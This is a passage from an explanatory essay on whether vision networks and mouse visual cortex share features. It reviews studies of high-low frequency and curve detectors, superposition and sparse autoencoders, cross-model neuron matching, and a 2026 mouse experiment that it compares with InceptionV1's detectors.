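Neurons in one group respond to fine texture, and neurons in the other respond to smooth areas. Schubert and colleagues call these groups the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. They tested the factors with artificial patterns of varying fineness, and each responded to the expected frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. The two maps are almost opposite, with one factor exciting a detector where the other inhibits it.

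A simplified detector with only two positions shows why this works. Its high-frequency factor has weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its low-frequency factor has the reverse. An image with fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right activates the first factor on the left and the second on the right, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the sides of the first image gives −2, which the network sets to zero. The detector therefore fires only when the fine texture is on the left and the smooth area is on the right, even though neither input is directional.

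The factorization doesn't capture everything. One of the earlier neurons already detects a contrast between textures, but its weights to one of the detectors followed the pattern of the high-frequency factor. The neuron could have served the other construction method, but then those weights should have formed a positive stripe down the middle.

InceptionV1's architecture may have helped to produce such a tidy result. The connection between the two layers passes through a bottleneck, which reduces the earlier neurons to a small number of combinations and then applies a 3×3 filter to those. The weights that Schubert and colleagues analyzed are the product of these two steps, so they were already made up of groups of neurons multiplied by maps, much as in the factorization.

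They addressed this concern by repeating the analysis on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, which don't have that bottleneck. In each network, they again found a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps.

The two patterns were recognisable and arranged in the same way in all four networks, which is significant because the detectors could have been built another way. The number of patterns is not evidence, since a factorization set to find two will always return two. The result goes well beyond matching neurons by eye, but it covers only a single step between layers, and the essay's standard of proof called for matching features over several. For the three extra networks, Schubert and colleagues identified the factors from generated images and did not report repeating the test with artificial patterns. The comparison did not include the network trained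 on Places.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) made a cruder comparison across datasets, looking at the main divisions in how the first two layers connect in one InceptionV1 model trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365. In both, the largest division separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to be frequency. This shows a similar overall organization in these early layers, but the comparison didn't match individual circuits between the models.

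### How closely anyone checked the other networks

The published evidence for curve detectors outside InceptionV1 is mostly visual. The group generated images for neurons in other networks and recognized curve detectors from the results. This is better evidence than correlation, because a generated image shows something about what causes a neuron to fire. But it corresponds to only one of the seven arguments, and the group did not publish hand-labeling, drawings or weight analysis for the other networks' curve detectors. Voss and colleagues report that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in one of the layer's parallel branches. They write that branches specializing in curves "anecdotally" seem common in other models, but they had carefully characterized only InceptionV1's.

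A single test can mislead even in InceptionV1. Based on its tuning, one neuron in the layer after mixed3b seemed to be an upward-facing curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Researchers could easily miss a similar mistake in VGG19 or AlexNet if they only looked at generated images.

The group planned three articles on curve detectors, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The first two appeared in 2020 and 2021, but the third is not in the series' list of published articles. As a result, there is no published comparison of curve circuits, although there is one for high-low frequency detectors.

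### Two families out of how many?

Olah and colleagues started from features they already knew in InceptionV1 and looked for them in other networks. They did not publish how many they failed to find, so a reader can't tell what fraction of the features they looked for recur. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up 25 of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers.

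After sorting those 1,056 neurons into families, the group reported a broader impression that the same families seemed to recur across models, even beyond the first layer. They also described some of the families as categories of convenience. In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. That provided plenty of material for a systematic count, and OpenAI had also released a tool called Microscope, a collection of images for every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. But the same slides list how widely features and circuits recur across models as an open question.

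Both families are also low-level, and comparing curve detectors can't establish whether networks share dog-head detectors. All the networks compared were convolutional image classifiers trained on photographs. The use of photographs may matter particularly for high-low frequency detectors, since cameras often blur the background behind a subject. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that an artificial dataset might not produce these detectors, though they expected to find them with most practical datasets.

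*Understanding RL Vision* describes a convolutional network from outside this group, trained to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels but only a handful of visual patterns. Its middle layer had recognisable detectors for coins, enemies and other objects, but its low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours. Beyond the first layer, images optimised to excite its neurons were featureless clouds of colour. Because this method, the usual way to identify features, failed, the network may still have had curve detectors. But the example shows that a convolutional architecture alone doesn't guarantee early layers like InceptionV1's.

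The proposed explanation is that interpretable features form when the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction, whether textures, shapes or whole objects. To test this, two researchers scored the middle-layer features of networks trained on different numbers of video game levels. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 game levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The scoring was subjective and not fully blind, and *Understanding RL Vision* calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, networks trained on varied photographs could share curve detectors that a network trained on simpler images might not learn.

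## Later tests in vision models and in mouse cortex

### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, help fill these gaps. This could be an example of what Olah and colleagues called superposition, where a network spreads a feature over several neurons that also detect other things. They had seen a clear case deeper in InceptionV1, where one layer has a dedicated car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They thought this saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

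Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for hidden features of this kind with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalizes activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero at any one position. For mixed3b, the list had eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, so it could include features that don't correspond to any single neuron.

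Gorton tested the resulting features on drawn curves, as the 2020 group had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations between those the known detectors covered. One double curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curve orientations and a leftover that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double curve feature shrank while the two single curve features grew.

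Gorton calls this "a very early report" and supports it with examples, not a systematic count. It covers only one network, so it is not direct evidence for universality, but it does affect how to interpret neuron-by-neuron comparisons. If one network has a neuron for a certain curve and another spreads that curve over several neurons, a search for matching neurons would miss the feature in the second network.

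Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this can lower a matching score. Suppose two networks represent the same uncorrelated features with equal variance. A neuron in the first network responds to one feature alone, and a neuron in the second responds equally to that feature and $n-1$ others. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. A feature that both networks represent can therefore fail to exceed a correlation of 0.5, the threshold that 92% of conv4 neurons missed in the 2015 experiment.

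Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Comparing autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features. The score also rose in the deep layers of ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starts. Some of the poor matches between deep layers may therefore come from how networks pack features into neurons. It is unclear how many, because nobody knows exactly which features a real network has.

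### Shared neurons across architectures and tasks

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, extended the search to high-level features, other architectures and other training tasks. They compared eight models:

- three convolutional networks, trained on class labels, on captions, or without labels
- two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them, both trained without labels
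- three generators, which produce images from random numbers

They showed the other five models 1,600 images from a generator and correlated every neuron in those models with every neuron in the generator, position by position. A pair counted as a match only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They then kept the generator neurons that had a match in every other model and grouped near-duplicates.

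This typically left about 50 shared concepts. Some were low-level, such as contours, shading and the colour red, and others were parts of objects, such as noses, ears and hands. Dravid and colleagues also used the matches to edit images. When they searched for a generator input that lowered one matched neuron's activation, the beer disappeared from a glass or the food from a plate. This is better evidence of what a neuron represents than correlation alone, though it tests only the neuron in the generator, not the neurons matched with it.

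Fifty is small for models with thousands of neurons each. The method is also open to the fur-and-dog objection. In one photograph-like image of a dog with no visible tongue, matched neurons in two models still fired where the tongue would normally be. Many comparisons used images of a single class, such as one breed of dog, in which the animal's parts nearly always appear together. *Rosetta Neurons* acknowledges the risk of spurious correlations. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps.

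Three years later, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, got round that problem with diffusion models that need only one step. They matched these with vision transformers trained in several other ways, using 50,000 generated images and a stricter rule under which each neuron had to be the other's single nearest neighbour. The models had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as

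$$R = cN^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of them. From the smallest models to the largest, $N$ rose about 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000. The formula implies that the shared number rose roughly four- to sevenfold, while the shared fraction fell to between a quarter and a half of its value in the smallest models. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches and no such trend, so most of the matches in trained models must result from training.

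The shared neurons were also easier to interpret. Dravid and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excited each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger vision models, GPT-5.4 found such a feature more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest. As a check, they had it predict which of ten new images would excite a neuron, and its predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The DINOv3 family did not fit the scaling pattern. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the constraints its training adds on the intermediate layers change how it organizes its features.

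*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why so few neurons match. Zhou and Klindt proved that the best solution for an idealized classifier with enough neurons recovers the underlying variables only up to a linear mixture. Getting one variable per neuron requires further conditions, including activations that can't be negative and pressure to keep them small.

### Shared directions, and features that don't recur

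If features are often mixtures of neurons, it makes sense to search for shared directions rather than shared neurons. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the final layers of three vision transformers. ViT had learned to classify ImageNet images, SigLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2, without labels, to represent different views of an image consistently. At each training step, the autoencoder translated one model's activations into a shared list of 6,144 concepts, then tried to reconstruct all three models' activations from that list.

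More than 1,000 concepts, from colours and curves to dog faces and groups of animals, fired about equally often in each model. But equal rates are a weak test of whether models learn the same features, because a concept could fire on 5% of image patches in every model without ever firing on the same patch in two of them.

Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often all three models fired together. They did so in 34% of SigLIP's firings, 33% of ViT's and 27% of DINOv2's. For the hundred or so concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions, the share was between 50% and 80%. The models seem to share many of their important features and far fewer of the rest.

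The training method also favours shared concepts, because a concept that helps to reconstruct three models reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. To check how much this affected the results, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for matching directions, defined as those with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 38% of the shared concepts had a match in ViT's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. The unmatched concepts may be real features that the separate autoencoders missed or products of the joint training. The most widely shared concepts were more likely to have a match.

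Some features did not recur. DINOv2 alone had concepts for lines converging towards a vanishing point, for tilted scenes and for the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to its training, which rewards consistency between views of the same scene. All three models had the curve concept, but DINOv2 responded more strongly to large curves. The word "analogous" can cover such a difference, but anyone compiling a table of visual features would have to decide whether to list one curve feature or several.

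A network's training history can matter as well as its task. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment on 20 pairs of small networks. The networks in each pair had different training histories, then received the same further training. Both ended up about 98.5% accurate, but they still disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, and a measure of the difference between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero. This is evidence against assuming that equally accurate networks must have the same internal representations. The measure compares whole layers, however, so it can't show whether either network lacked a particular feature.

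### The essay's biological test

If universality holds across artificial networks, it might extend to brains. Olah and colleagues noted that biologists already believed some neurons in the brain detect curves. They thought it would be more impressive if artificial networks predicted a feature unknown in biology and someone then found it in the brain. They wrote that this "would be extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Neuroscientists they had spoken to suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

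A possible counterpart appeared six years later. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied the first area of the mouse's cortex to process what the eyes see. Textbooks describe two main kinds of neuron there. Simple cells behave much like Gabor filters and respond to an edge at an exact position. Complex cells respond to edges of one orientation but tolerate small shifts. Ding and colleagues wanted to find out what else neurons tolerate, without deciding in advance which images to try. Their procedure took two days:

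1. On the first day, they showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of neurons at once, using a microscope that detects the calcium released when neurons fire.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then used this model to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, followed by 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but should still produce at least 85% of that response.
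3. On the second day, they showed the generated images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

The second step is close to feature visualization with a reward for variety, applied to a model of a brain. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between the model's predictions and the actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correcting for noise. When shown to eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image in 500 neurons, short of the predicted 85%. Control images that were closer to the best image pixel by pixel, but altered in random directions, produced much weaker responses.

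For many neurons, one part stayed the same in all 20 varied images, while the rest showed different pieces of a single texture. To test this description, Ding and colleagues built new images by keeping the fixed part and filling the rest with random crops of the texture. These produced 86% as much activity in the mice as the original varied images. Filling the whole field with texture produced 31% as much, so the neurons were not simply texture detectors.

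The texture-tolerant part also tended to prefer finer patterns, with a higher preferred spatial frequency than the fixed part in 76.5% of neurons. This figure comes from generated images for 1,200 randomly chosen neurons in six mice, not from all 33,714. Simulated simple and complex cells showed almost no such difference.

Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help find the boundaries of objects. They took bird photographs in which people had outlined the bird, and replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns called gratings. For 99.1% of neurons, the crop that excited the neuron most contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a crop with a single grating.

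### How close is the parallel?

Ding and colleagues write that the difference between the two parts "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. In *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release, co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings from the second day support this for the generated images and for the two-part structure. But Ding and colleagues ran the grating test only in the model, so it is still a prediction that mouse neurons prefer boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. Because the model is itself a convolutional network, this prediction is worth testing in mice before using the result to compare brains with convolutional networks.

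The descriptions don't match exactly either. The neurons that feed InceptionV1's detectors are mostly insensitive to orientation, whereas the fixed part of a mouse neuron's field responds best to a particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues blanked out that part of the best image, the response in the mice fell to 74%, even though a blank area is as smooth as possible. Replacing the fixed part of the two-part images with random pieces of photographs lowered the response to 55%. The mouse neurons therefore seem more specific on their coarse side than the artificial detectors. It would also help to know whether the mouse neurons come in families covering every orientation, as the artificial detectors do.

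Still, a resemblance between a mouse and InceptionV1 is harder to attribute to shared training data than one between two image classifiers. The mouse's visual cortex developed without ImageNet, so neither the dataset's labels nor the blurred backgrounds in its photographs can explain what the mouse's neurons prefer. A more plausible explanation is that both the mouse and the model need to separate objects from their surroundings.

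It is less clear whether this counts as the successful prediction that the essay described. The artificial detectors were described years before the mouse result, as a prediction would require, but Ding and colleagues did not set out to find similar neurons. Their open-ended search makes it less likely that they saw two-part neurons because they expected to, but it also means that nobody had said beforehand how close a match would have to be. The two groups also had some connection, since "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn, later a co-author of the mouse paper, for discussing its links with neuroscience.

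The match also concerns what the neurons respond to, not how the brain builds them. Ding and colleagues did examine wiring in a separate dataset, which combines recordings from a mouse with a map of its synapses. Among 706 connected pairs of neurons, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending one. That fits the general idea of building complex detectors from simpler ones, but it does not show whether two-part neurons combine inputs for fine and smooth texture in opposite halves of their field, as the circuit shared by four artificial networks does.

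Finally, the evidence comes only from mice. People also use spatial frequency to tell objects from backgrounds, and often see the finer-grained region as the object, but this perception could have many causes in the brain. Ding and colleagues say that the results still have to be compared with other species, such as monkeys, and that the primary visual cortex of primates differs from the mouse's in important ways.
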